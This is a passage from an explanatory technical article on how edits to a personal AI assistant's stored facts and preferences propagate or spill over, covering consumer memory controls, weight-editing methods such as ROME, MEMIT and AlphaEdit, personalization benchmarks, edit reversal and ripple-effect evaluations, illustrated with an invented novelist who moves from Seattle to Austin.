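# Side effects of user-directed edits to a personal model's beliefs and values

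## What an edit to a personal model is, and when it counts as local

A personal model is an AI assistant adapted to one person through its weights, its activations or a stored record about that person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are personal models because each can keep notes about its users and draw on those notes when answering. The companies let users change the notes because some are wrong from the start and others become outdated. An edit is a deliberate change to one thing the model holds about the user or prefers on the user's behalf.

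Edits have side effects because the things a model holds about someone are connected. A user's home address affects her time zone, commute and choice of dentist. A request for gentler criticism may change the content of the criticism as well as its tone. The user usually sees only the line she changed, so it is hard for her to tell whether the edit had the right consequences and left everything else unchanged.

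### Where an assistant holds information about its user

Each of these assistants runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time. The model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the input text containing the user's question and anything the company's software adds. To get from prompt to answer, the model computes intermediate numbers called activations. Information about a user can enter through the weights, the prompt or the activations. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides agent memory in much the same way, into token-level memory (mostly stored text), parametric memory (weights) and latent memory (the model's internal representations).

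Fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) and weight editing (changing the parameters to install one new answer) both put the information into the model's weights. Nobody can then read it directly, and a company with millions of users would need separate weights for each of them. Adapters ease the second problem. In the common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional weights for each user, which the software can swap between conversations.

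A steering vector is a direction, in practice a fixed list of numbers. The software adds it to the activations while the model answers, to strengthen a trait or value without changing the weights. This method suits a trait such as warmth much better than a fact such as a street address.

A personal model can also use stored text, which the software keeps in a file or database and copies into the prompt. Some of this text goes into every prompt. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the company's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, summarizes the user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to each new conversation outside a project. A short description included in every prompt is called a profile. The software retrieves other text only when a question seems to call for it, as when Claude searches past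 chats for relevant passages.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, argue for storing a user's preferences in the model's weights rather than in its prompt. They say that instructions in a prompt become less effective as a conversation grows, and give the example of a user who has declared a shellfish allergy. An assistant that has the allergy only in its prompt later recommends crawfish étouffée and oysters, while the model with edited weights recommends only shellfish-free dishes. The advantage of text is that the user can read it and correct it without any retraining.

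### What users can edit today

Consumer assistants let users edit the text stored about them. ChatGPT's users can type a correction into a memory summary, highlight a passage to correct, or change individual saved memories, though OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the controls vary by plan and region. Claude keeps a list of topics that the user can open, rewrite or delete. Gemini has an editable summary with categories for background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, plus a history of changes. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported its release in November 2026, officially for American adults with a paid plan, but also found it working on a free account outside the United States. Copilot's users edit by conversation. Microsoft tells them to ask Copilot to remember or forget something, then check the result by asking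 "What do you know about me?"

ChatGPT also has settings for its manner, such as Warmth, which can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* does not explain how the setting is implemented, so it could be a line of prompt text, a steering vector or something else.

None of the four companies describes a control that lets users rewrite the weights or an adapter. Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini refers to a user's photos and emails when it replies but is not trained directly on them. The company says it does train on prompts and responses after filtering or obscuring personal data. Weight edits to personal models are still a research technique. Huang and colleagues tested their edits on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

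### Kinds of edit, and an invented user

A fact about the user, such as where she lives or whether she owns a car, is true or false regardless of what she wants. The user is the final authority on her preferences, such as a preference for vegetarian recipes. A value is broader than a preference. It ranks conflicting considerations, such as privacy ahead of convenience, so it affects decisions that nobody listed in advance. A self-description is a judgement about oneself, such as "patient teacher" or "bad with money". The user is entitled to choose how an assistant describes her, but choosing a description does not make it accurate.

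These kinds overlap. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new ChatGPT memory system, lists "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference because it determines which local options are worth suggesting, for example when the user asks for dinner ideas. The same sentence serves as a fact if she asks where she lives.

Take an invented user, Dana, who is writing her first novel and uses one assistant for nearly everything. She makes three edits:

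- She moves house, and changes her home from Seattle to Austin.
- Tired of harsh notes on her chapters, she asks for encouraging instead of blunt feedback.
- She finds the words "beginning novelist" in her profile and changes them to "gifted novelist". Her manuscript is the same as it was the day before.

The first edit changes a fact, and the third changes a self-description. The second looks like a preference, and it is narrow if the assistant takes it as a wish about the tone of notes on her fiction. But if the assistant takes it as an instruction to put kindness before candour, it is a value, and it also affects how the assistant answers her questions about a tax return or a worrying symptom.

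### Propagation and preservation

Propagation is the wanted spread of an edit to whatever follows from it. Preservation is the requirement that everything else stay unchanged, which the editing literature calls locality or specificity. An edit counts as local here if it satisfies both, changing only its target and what follows from it.

| Question | Right answer before the edit | Right answer after it |
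|---|---|---|
| Which city do I live in? | Seattle | Austin |
| What time zone am I in? | Pacific | Central |
| Which country do I live in? | United States | United States |
| Where did I start writing my novel? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Where does my sister live? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Do I cycle to work? | Yes | Unknown |

An edit can change too little. For example, the assistant may answer "Austin" when Dana asks about her city but still schedule her calls in Pacific time. OpenAI's announcement describes a similar failure caused by a stale memory, which is a stored fact that later information has made untrue. A user who has returned home to California from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open. Working from the outdated location, the assistant uses Singapore time, 5:19 on a Sunday morning, and lists all-night restaurants there.

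An edit can also change too much. The assistant might conclude that Dana's sister moved to Austin too, or lose the fact that Dana used to live in Seattle. OpenAI describes a system that avoids the second mistake. When a trip ends, it rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Similarly, the assistant should keep a record that Dana lived in Seattle before she moved.

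Whether Dana still cycles to work is harder to settle. The move takes away the reason for believing that she does, but gives no reason to believe that she doesn't. She may have a new office eight miles up a highway, work from home now, or cycle exactly as before. A careful assistant would stop relying on the entry and ask her when it matters. A procedure that sorts stored facts only into those to replace and those to keep has no category for this one.

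Even when the consequence of an edit is well understood, it may not follow, because the old fact may be stored in several places. According to OpenAI, remembered information can be in the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and connected apps, and the option labelled "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Gemini by default takes a user's general location from her internet address or from the home or work address in her Google Account, according to Google (2026). Dana could correct her memory summary and still have Seattle in her account settings. Anthropic's broader promise for Claude, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, is that a user who corrects her employer's old name in one file will find it right in every later conversation. That promise does not extend to updating a second file that mentions the old name,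 or a commute that depended on the old address.

### The formal goal, and where "covered" ends

Researchers usually state the aim as a condition on the model before and after the edit. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, *f* is the original model, a function from inputs to answers, and *f\** is the edited one. An edit starts from a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object, here (Dana, home city, Seattle), and replaces the object with a new one, *o\**, here Austin. A function *I* turns the subject and relation into the set of questions that the edit covers, *X*ₑ = *I*(*s*, *r*). With several edits, the covered set *X*_E is all of these sets together. The goal is then:

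> minimise the average of *L*(*f\**(*x*), *y\**) over the covered inputs *x* in *X*_E,
> subject to *f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* outside *X*_E.

Here *y\** is the desired new answer and *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from *y\**. In words, the edited model should give the new answer on everything the edit covers and exactly the old answer on everything else.

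This condition depends on *I*, which the formula does not specify. If *I* returns only "Where do I live?" and rewordings of it, then "What time zone am I in?" lies outside the covered set, and the constraint requires the answer "Pacific." A model could meet the condition perfectly and still get Dana's time zone wrong. If *I* instead returns every question about Dana, the time zone is covered, but so are her allergies and her sister, and the constraint no longer protects those answers. Without a boundary, we can't tell whether a changed answer is successful propagation or failed preservation, and researchers disagree about where to draw it.

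Huang and colleagues define the intended scope of an edit broadly in their benchmark, User Preference Question Answering (UPQA). For a user who likes hiking, the test includes "What's my hobby?", a rewording of that question, a request for gear recommendations, and "What should I do this weekend?" The weekend question doesn't mention hiking, and many other facts about the user are just as relevant to it. They also adapted an existing benchmark, PrefEval, in which a user with a severe peanut allergy asks about restaurants in Thailand. They reduced the case to a subject, "restaurants", and a target, "peanut-free". Read literally, that pair also covers restaurants for a colleague who can eat anything. An edit can also affect far fewer answers than intended. In their tests, ROME, a method that makes a small targeted change to the weights, did well on direct questions, but its edits failed to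 carry over to rewordings, indirect questions and requests for recommendations.

Where the information is stored affects how hard the constraint is to meet. Hu and colleagues write an agent's action as a function of what it observes, the task, and a signal *m* that it retrieves from a memory store *M*. A memory edit changes *M* but not the function. If Dana asks about a pasta recipe and retrieval returns the same text as before, the model reads an identical prompt, so preservation holds apart from the ordinary randomness of its answers. However, retrieval may miss the Austin entry when she asks about her time zone. A profile avoids that failure by including "Austin" in every prompt, but this also changes the pasta prompt, so preservation depends on the model ignoring an irrelevant line. A weight edit changes the function itself, so in principle any answer can change.

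Dana's other two edits are hard to fit into the formula for a different reason, which is that part of a single answer should change and part should stay the same. When she submits a chapter after asking for encouragement, the wording of the reply should change, but the verdict on whether the plot holds together should not, so her question is only partly in the covered set. One fix is to separate an answer's manner from its substance and apply the equality only to the substance. OpenAI describes its style settings in a similar way, saying they keep "the same capabilities" while adjusting the "vibe". In its own example, however, the advice differs as well as the tone. Asked for job interview tips, the warmer sample answer reassures the user and suggests telling strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The cooler one also suggests researching the company and confirming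 the logistics. These are two short samples written to show a difference in tone, so they are weak evidence of how the setting behaves.

It is unclear how much should follow from "gifted novelist". A stored skill level has a legitimate use, since an assistant might explain point of view to a beginner but not to a more practised writer, and Dana may want that. But whether her chapter is ready to send to an agent depends on the chapter. If adding "gifted" changes the assistant's answer from "not yet" to "yes", the edit has changed the assessment without any new evidence about the writing.

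## Writing a fact about the user into the model's weights

Weight editing began as a way to correct facts about the world. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built "locate-then-edit" methods, which find the part of the network that recalls a fact and alter one or more matrices there. In 2025 and 2026, two groups tried these methods on facts about users.

### Finding the layer that recalls a fact

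*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which the later methods build on. The paper represents each fact as a subject–relation–object triple, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle).

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these blocks supplies the word "Seattle". They used a procedure called causal tracing, with three kinds of run:

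1. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations.
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less probable.
3. They repeated the noisy run, each time putting back one of the recorded activations, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

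Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of the effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

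### The ROME update

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first helps turn the subject into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. The second, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value *v* = *Wk*, which later layers use to produce the answer. ROME changes only *W*, so that the same key gives a different value.

To get the key for Dana, the software would run her name through the model after 50 short random prefixes and average the results. The new value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which numbers mean "lives in Austin". The software searches for a value that makes the model likely to answer "Austin" when it replaces the block's normal output. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Dana is a", to protect the model's general picture of her. ROME then changes the matrix:

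> *Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v\** − *Wk\**) / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**)

*Ŵ* is the edited matrix, *k\** is the subject's key and *v\** is the new value. The original matrix returns *Wk\** for that key, so the edit must change the output by *v\** − *Wk\**. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily the model's keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, keeps the change small in the heavily used directions. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator scales the change so that *Ŵk\** equals *v\** exactly. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

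A small example shows how an edit to a fact about one person can affect another. Suppose each key and value has two numbers, and the value for Seattle is (1, 0) and the value for Austin is (0, 1). Dana's key is (1, 1) and her sister's is (1, 0). The matrix *W* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it returns Seattle for both. The edit should change Dana's city to Austin, so the output for her key must change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

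*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) explains ROME with a simplified formula that leaves out *C*. With this formula, the change to the matrix is the gap times Dana's key, divided by 2, which gives the rows (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The edited matrix returns (0, 1) for Dana, as it should. For her sister it returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway to Austin, because the two keys overlap.

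Now suppose the model uses the first position of the key nine times as heavily as the second, so that *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *C*⁻¹*k\** is (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and *Λ* is (−0.9, 0.9). The change has rows (−0.1, −0.9) and (0.1, 0.9). Dana's value still changes fully to Austin, but her sister's value is now (0.9, 0.1), much closer to Seattle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They inserted the statements into GPT-2 XL one at a time. ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for nearly every statement and for 96.4% of rewordings. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. After ordinary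 fine-tuning of one layer, the figure was 40.4%.

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Likewise, after an edit to record that Dana lives in Austin, her model might still be unable to answer which member of her family lives there.

### Many facts at once, and protected facts

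ROME also handles only one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that its performance was declining by 32 edits. Their own method, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch together:

> *Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*Δ* is the change to add to *W*. The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of *R* are their gaps. *C*₀ is ROME's *C* multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to favour old facts over new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

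*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT both balance inserting new facts against preserving old ones, but ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts the best overall compromise. If *C*₀ in the tiny case has the same 9 and 1, MEMIT moves Dana only to (0.47, 0.53), just over halfway, and leaves her sister at (0.95, 0.05). MEMIT does much better on real edits. With 10,000 CounterFact statements in GPT-J, it succeeded on 98.9% of direct prompts and 88.6% of rewordings, though the score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% in the unedited model to 73.7%.

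Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a restriction on where the change can go. They collect the keys of facts to protect, *K*₀, in practice from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then work out which directions those keys use and discard every direction with more than negligible use. The directions that remain make up the null space, and a projection matrix *P* removes from any change the part that lies outside it. The projected change has no effect on the protected keys, because *ΔPK*₀ = 0 and therefore:

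> (*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

With this in place, AlphaEdit can optimize mainly for getting the new facts right. It also penalizes the size of the change and any disturbance to facts from earlier edits.

In the tiny case, let the sister's key be the only protected one. *P* then keeps the second position of the key and removes the first. Without the size penalty, which would stop so small an example halfway, the change has rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). Dana moves to Austin and her sister stays exactly where she was. But consider someone else whose key is (0, 1), and for whom the matrix used to return nothing at all:

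| Update | Dana, key (1, 1) | Sister, key (1, 0) | Someone else, key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| ROME, leaving out *C* | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.9) |
| MEMIT | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.95, 0.05) | (−0.47, 0.47) |
| AlphaEdit | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

AlphaEdit protects the sister completely, but the unprotected person shows the largest change in the table. The guarantee covers only the keys on the list. This limit probably helps explain why a method with a proof of preservation still lowers the model's score on CounterFact's similar subjects. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues measured 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced the AlphaEdit figure, at 69.0%. The list matters even more for a personal model, because a sample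 of Wikipedia facts contains nothing about Dana's sister. Somebody would have to add the user's own facts to it.

How well the method works also depends on the model's design. Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8% success on direct prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, but only 48.9% with Phi-3 and 45.3% with Gemma 2. They suspect that Phi-3's merged matrices and an extra normalisation step in Gemma 2 break the assumptions behind the formula.

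### User preferences as edits

Using these methods to edit facts about a user raises a problem that is mostly absent with encyclopaedic facts. ROME computes the key from the subject alone, and nearly everything a personal model stores about Dana has the same subject. Her home city, allergies and novel would share one key, which retrieves one value. When ROME searches for a new value to change her city, nothing in the search specifically protects what the model stores about her allergies.

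Both groups that edited user information got around this by using the topic as the subject. In Personalization Editing, the December 2025 framework from Huang and colleagues, the subject is a category such as "hobby" and the object is the user's answer, such as "cycling". The key then doesn't identify the user, so a question about the user's sister's hobby may retrieve the user's own hobby instead.

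The framework adds clusters of synonyms to several existing editing methods. For the cyclist, it groups the subject "hobby" with near-equivalents such as "pastime" and "leisure activity", and the target "cycling" with "biking" and "pedal pushing". The edit then links the whole group of subjects to the whole group of targets.

To build the UPQA test set, Huang and colleagues took personal attributes from a collection of synthetic conversations and had Claude Sonnet 4 write questions about each one. They collected more than 1,000 preferences and sampled a balanced subset. If the attribute is "My favorite food is ice cream", the direct question is "What's my food preference?" The reworded one is "What kind of food do I like best?" and the implicit one is "What should I have for dessert tonight?" On 100 preferences, Llama 3 8B gave these percentages of correct answers:

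| Method | Direct | Reworded | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with masking (FT-M) | 100 | 99.7 | 95 |
| LoRA adapter | 100 | 99 | 89.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) | 38 | 39 | 36.3 |
| ROME | 98 | 26 | 4 |
| GRACE, which stores edits in an added lookup table | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| In-context editing (ICE), which changes only the prompt | 74 | 73 | 3 |

ROME's failure to generalise was worse on the other three models, where it answered between 1% and 7% of the reworded questions. Yet ROME had handled 96.4% of rewordings in CounterFact, probably because a rewording there still names Pierre Curie, so the model still computes his key. "What kind of food do I like best?" doesn't contain the phrase "food preference", so the model may never compute the key that ROME edited. Synonym clusters address this by linking the edit to more phrases. Larger clusters improved the scores on reworded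 and implicit questions, and most of the gain on implicit questions came by a cluster size of three.

The high scores for FT-M and LoRA are harder to interpret because the preference should influence the answer to every UPQA question. UPQA has no question about what to serve a guest who dislikes ice cream, for example, so a model that brought up ice cream at every opportunity would score very well. Huang and colleagues also tested general knowledge and reasoning, which changed little, but those tests would not detect a preference that affects related questions where it doesn't belong.

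The prompt-only scores also look too low to represent good prompting. With in-context editing, which puts the preference in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered only 9.7% of the direct questions but 46.7% of the reworded ones. The reworded questions are harder, so the low score on the direct ones probably comes from a problem with the wording or format of the prompt.

Huang and colleagues' best evidence for persistence comes from a ten-turn test based on PrefEval. For the prompting methods, the user states a preference, has several turns of unrelated conversation, and then asks a question to which the preference is relevant. For the edited models, the preference is in the weights and never appears in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer showed any awareness of the preference. The edited models' answers did so at a high rate through all ten turns,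 while the rate for prompting fell below 20% by the eighth.

That is a large difference, but the experiment has no retrieval baseline, in which a system looks up the stored preference and adds it to the prompt when the question arrives. Huang and colleagues say that their dataset is too small for meaningful retrieval, and that earlier work found the same multi-turn limits in retrieval systems as in prompting. The first reason is weak here, because a real user's list of preferences is also small. Memory systems in consumer assistants already reinsert stored text, so a comparison with retrieval would matter most to a company choosing between retrieval and weight edits.

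### Thirty people's opinions in the weights

Huang, Chen and Yen (August 2026) did include retrieval in *PERSONAEDIT*. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of real Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys on social and political questions. They chose 30 respondents who had taken part in all 15 rounds: ten whose answers the unedited model predicted relatively well, ten whose answers it predicted badly, and ten in between.

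PersonaEdit turns each survey answer into a triple of subject, relation and object. For a question about how much the respondent worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack, the subject is "victim of a terrorist attack", the relation is the rest of the question, and the object is the answer, "Worry a little". The method then selects a representative sample of answers to insert. It groups the questions by the activations they produce inside the model and takes those nearest the centre of each group, with more from the larger groups. In the main experiment, the researchers used AlphaEdit to write 200 of each respondent's answers into Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the model on other questions, more than 700 for most respondents.

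The retrieval baseline used keyword search to find the three most relevant earlier answers and put them in the prompt, together with a persona description that included details such as age, gender and income.

| Model and information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited, no user information | 33.38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited, retrieval and persona in the prompt | 44.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited, nothing added to the prompt | 44.67% |
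| Llama 3.1 8B, edited, retrieval and persona in the prompt | 47.00% |
| GPT-5.4, no user information | 37.63% |
| GPT-5.4, retrieval and persona in the prompt | 51.51% |

Editing and prompting differed by 0.07 points (*p* = 0.94), so there is no evidence that either is better. Adding the edits to the full prompt raised accuracy by a statistically significant 2.4 points, and 25 of the 30 respondents benefited. The effects of the edits and the prompt therefore overlap only partly.

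The comparison is uneven, though, because the edited model had 200 of the respondent's answers in its weights, while the prompted one was given three at a time. All 200 are short enough to fit easily in a current model's prompt, but the study doesn't include that condition. Part of the gain from editing may also have little to do with the individual, since editing could teach the model the wording of the survey's answer options or the answers that most Americans give. A useful control would be to insert one respondent's answers and then predict another's.

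A smaller experiment in the same paper gives some reason for that suspicion. For each of ten respondents, the researchers inserted 120 answers from a single topic. Accuracy on those 120 questions rose by about 50 points. On other questions about the same topic, it rose by only 1.6 points on average, and four of the ten respondents did worse, one of them by almost 12 points. On unrelated topics, it rose by 3.5 points on average, and nine of the ten improved. If the edits had mainly conveyed what a person thinks about the topic, accuracy should have improved more, and more consistently, on that topic than on unrelated ones. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that an edit may also change answers that don't follow from it.

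The editing method mattered a great deal. ROME barely changed Llama's accuracy on the inserted questions, which went from 39.7% to 39.3%. AlphaEdit raised it to 89.5%, and to 66.3% when the questions were reworded. MEMIT's results were close to AlphaEdit's. Accuracy on new questions also rose with the number of edits, from 38.2% with 20 answers per person to 42.6% with 120.

### The case for weights, and what remains unsettled

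The best argument for weight edits is that an edited preference survives a long conversation, takes no space in the prompt, and never has to be retrieved. Storage need not be a serious obstacle, because a rank-one change is one column times one row. A company could store those two lists of numbers for each edit and add the change to the shared weights when the user starts a conversation, much as it would with an adapter.

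*In-Cell Learning* (2026) supports the point about saving prompt tokens, using a different technique for putting new facts into weights. With the facts in the weights, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 82% of questions correctly and a 4-billion-parameter model answered 90%. The prompt was 75 tokens long, compared with 90 to 827 for the retrieval methods. Combining weights and retrieval raised accuracy to 98–99%, but when keyword search supplied the wrong passage, the smaller model sometimes missed a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The facts were not about users, but the overall pattern resembles PersonaEdit's, with each source of information adding something to the other.

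All of these experiments edited small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Larger models make better use of what is in the prompt, and the survey results suggest that this could matter. GPT-5.4 with only a prompt beat the edited Llama by 4.5 points, even when Llama had the same kind of prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI can edit GPT-5.4's weights, so it is unknown whether edits would improve a model that strong. Huang, Chen and Yen point out that prompting requires supplying the user's information again every time. But editing takes computing time too. Inserting 200 answers for one person took about two hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre chip, after a one-off calculation of about 25 hours for AlphaEdit's projection.

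### Undoing an edit

A user who can edit her record will expect to be able to undo an edit. She can simply delete a line of stored text, but undoing a change to the weights depends on what the company has kept. If it has the original model and a list of the user's edits, it can drop one entry and apply the rest again, which at PersonaEdit's speed could take hours. Subtracting a single saved change is quick, but it cleanly undoes only the most recent edit, because the software measured the gap each later edit had to close with the earlier edits already in place.

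Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied the harder case, in which the original weights are gone. They reasoned that an edit has to be unusually prominent in the matrix to override the old answer, so they broke the edited matrix into components and removed the strongest few. After a single ROME edit, this restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5. The same prominence creates a privacy problem. They also trained a model to recover the inserted answer from the edited matrix without being given the question, and it was right for about 96% of ROME edits to Llama 3. An attacker who obtained Dana's edited weights might be able to recover "Austin" from them.

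A user with many edits would usually want to reverse only some of them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 of them, again without the original weights. Their method weakens selected entries within the strong components, whereas Youssef and colleagues removed whole components. On Llama 3 8B, with AlphaEdit used to edit CounterFact facts, only 50% of the reversed answers matched the original model's, and 57% of the edits that should have stayed still gave the edited model's answer. Using AlphaEdit to write estimates of the old answers back in restored about as many of the original answers (51%) and kept 79% of the other edits. Results were better for ROME edits and for the older GPT-2 XL.

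*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping edits separate from the start. Its system, SoLA, gives each edit its own key in a routing table. When the researchers deleted a key, the model returned to its original answer and the other edits still worked. However, an edit takes effect only when the router matches a question to the right key, so an unexpected wording could cause the edit to be missed. This is also the main weakness of retrieving stored text.

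## Testing whether the consequences of a weight edit follow

Most of the scores in the previous section measure whether a model can repeat a new fact, recognise it in other words or use it in a recommendation. They would not reveal that a model says "Austin" but still schedules Dana's calls in Pacific time. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether edited models apply the consequences of a new fact, nearly always using facts about famous people and places.

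### RippleEdits and its six criteria

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built a benchmark for it, RippleEdits. They created the edits from facts in Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples. They report 5,000 edits in the abstract, but the three subsets they list add up to 4,000. For 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling", they worked out by hand which other relations depend on each one. They then used software to apply these rules and generate roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact.

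One edit inserts the false claim that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows what each of the six criteria requires after that edit, with a matching example for Dana's move.

| Criterion | Prince gains a sibling | Dana moves to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has a sibling, Prince | Dana is one of the family members who live in Austin |
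| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Dana's time zone is Central |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The author of Dana's novel lives in Austin |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | The answer is the same when a question uses Dana's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Seattle is still one of the cities where Dana has lived |
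| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person | Dana is still writing a novel |

The first four criteria measure propagation, and the last two measure preservation in the broad sense. The criterion named "preservation" is narrower and covers only the other correct answers to the edited question.

The original results are dated, since the models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, the first LLaMA and GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a small network to adjust each weight update. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Aliases caused few problems, but accuracy on logical generalisation varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more facts attached to it.

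The best method put the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and changed no weights. On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average, and GPT-3 with the same kind of prompt averaged between 78% and 90% on the three subsets. So the models could often work out the consequences of a fact in the prompt, even when they could not do so after an edit wrote it into their weights.

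The test counts an answer such as "unknown" as a failure, because the rules always supply a right answer. Such abstentions made up 45% of a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA and 71% of the prompt's. The scores also leave out edits that did not take hold and questions that the model could not answer beforehand. That is reasonable for studying consequences, but it means that each method is scored on its own set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to 100 edits, and the number that counted towards the score varied from 18 to 99 between conditions. The paper warns against comparing the scores directly.

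### Questions that need more than one fact

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced more than 9,000 questions that require two to four facts, at least one of them edited. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reprints a typical case. One edit changes the citizenship of the music manager Lou Pearlman from the United States to India, and a second changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Taloga. The right answer to "What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged?" then changes from Washington to Taloga. *HyperPatch* (2026) counts 1,868 cases in a separate set based on real changes.

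Some of the benchmark's edits conflict with each other. When researchers loaded all the edits from a widely used sample of 3,000 cases at once, edits from one case changed the right answers to others. *DeepEdit* (2024) counted 998 answers that became wrong this way. Recent work uses a revised sample, but the standard editing methods still do badly on it. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), accuracy after 100 edits to a single model was 3.3% for ROME, 14.5% for MEMIT and 16.2% for AlphaEdit, and it fell to nearly zero as edits accumulated.

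MQuAKE averages also combine easy questions with hard ones, as Shi (2026) points out in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. "In which city does the author of this novel live?" is easy because the answer, "Austin", is the word the edit trained the model to produce. "What time zone does Dana live in?" is harder because the answer, "Central", was not in the edit, so the model has to get from Dana to Austin and then to Austin's time zone. In Shi's test of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, 241 of 300 cases were easy. Ordinary fine-tuning of an adapter got 81–89% of the easy cases right but only about 30% of the hard ones, on all three models tested. Before any edit, the same models answered 51–54% of the hard questions from their own knowledge.

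Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning puts the new fact in the wrong part of the model. To answer a two-step question, the model forms an internal representation of the intermediate entity, the "bridge", and uses it from the middle layers onward. Fine-tuning mainly changes processing near the model's output. In Dana's case, the model would learn to say "Austin" while its bridge representation still resembled Seattle. Shi tested this by replacing the activation at the bridge with the one the unedited model produces when it reads the new entity's name. On the hard questions in fill-in-the-blank form, this single replacement raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method, without further training. The model evidently still had the knowledge needed for the second step.

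Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

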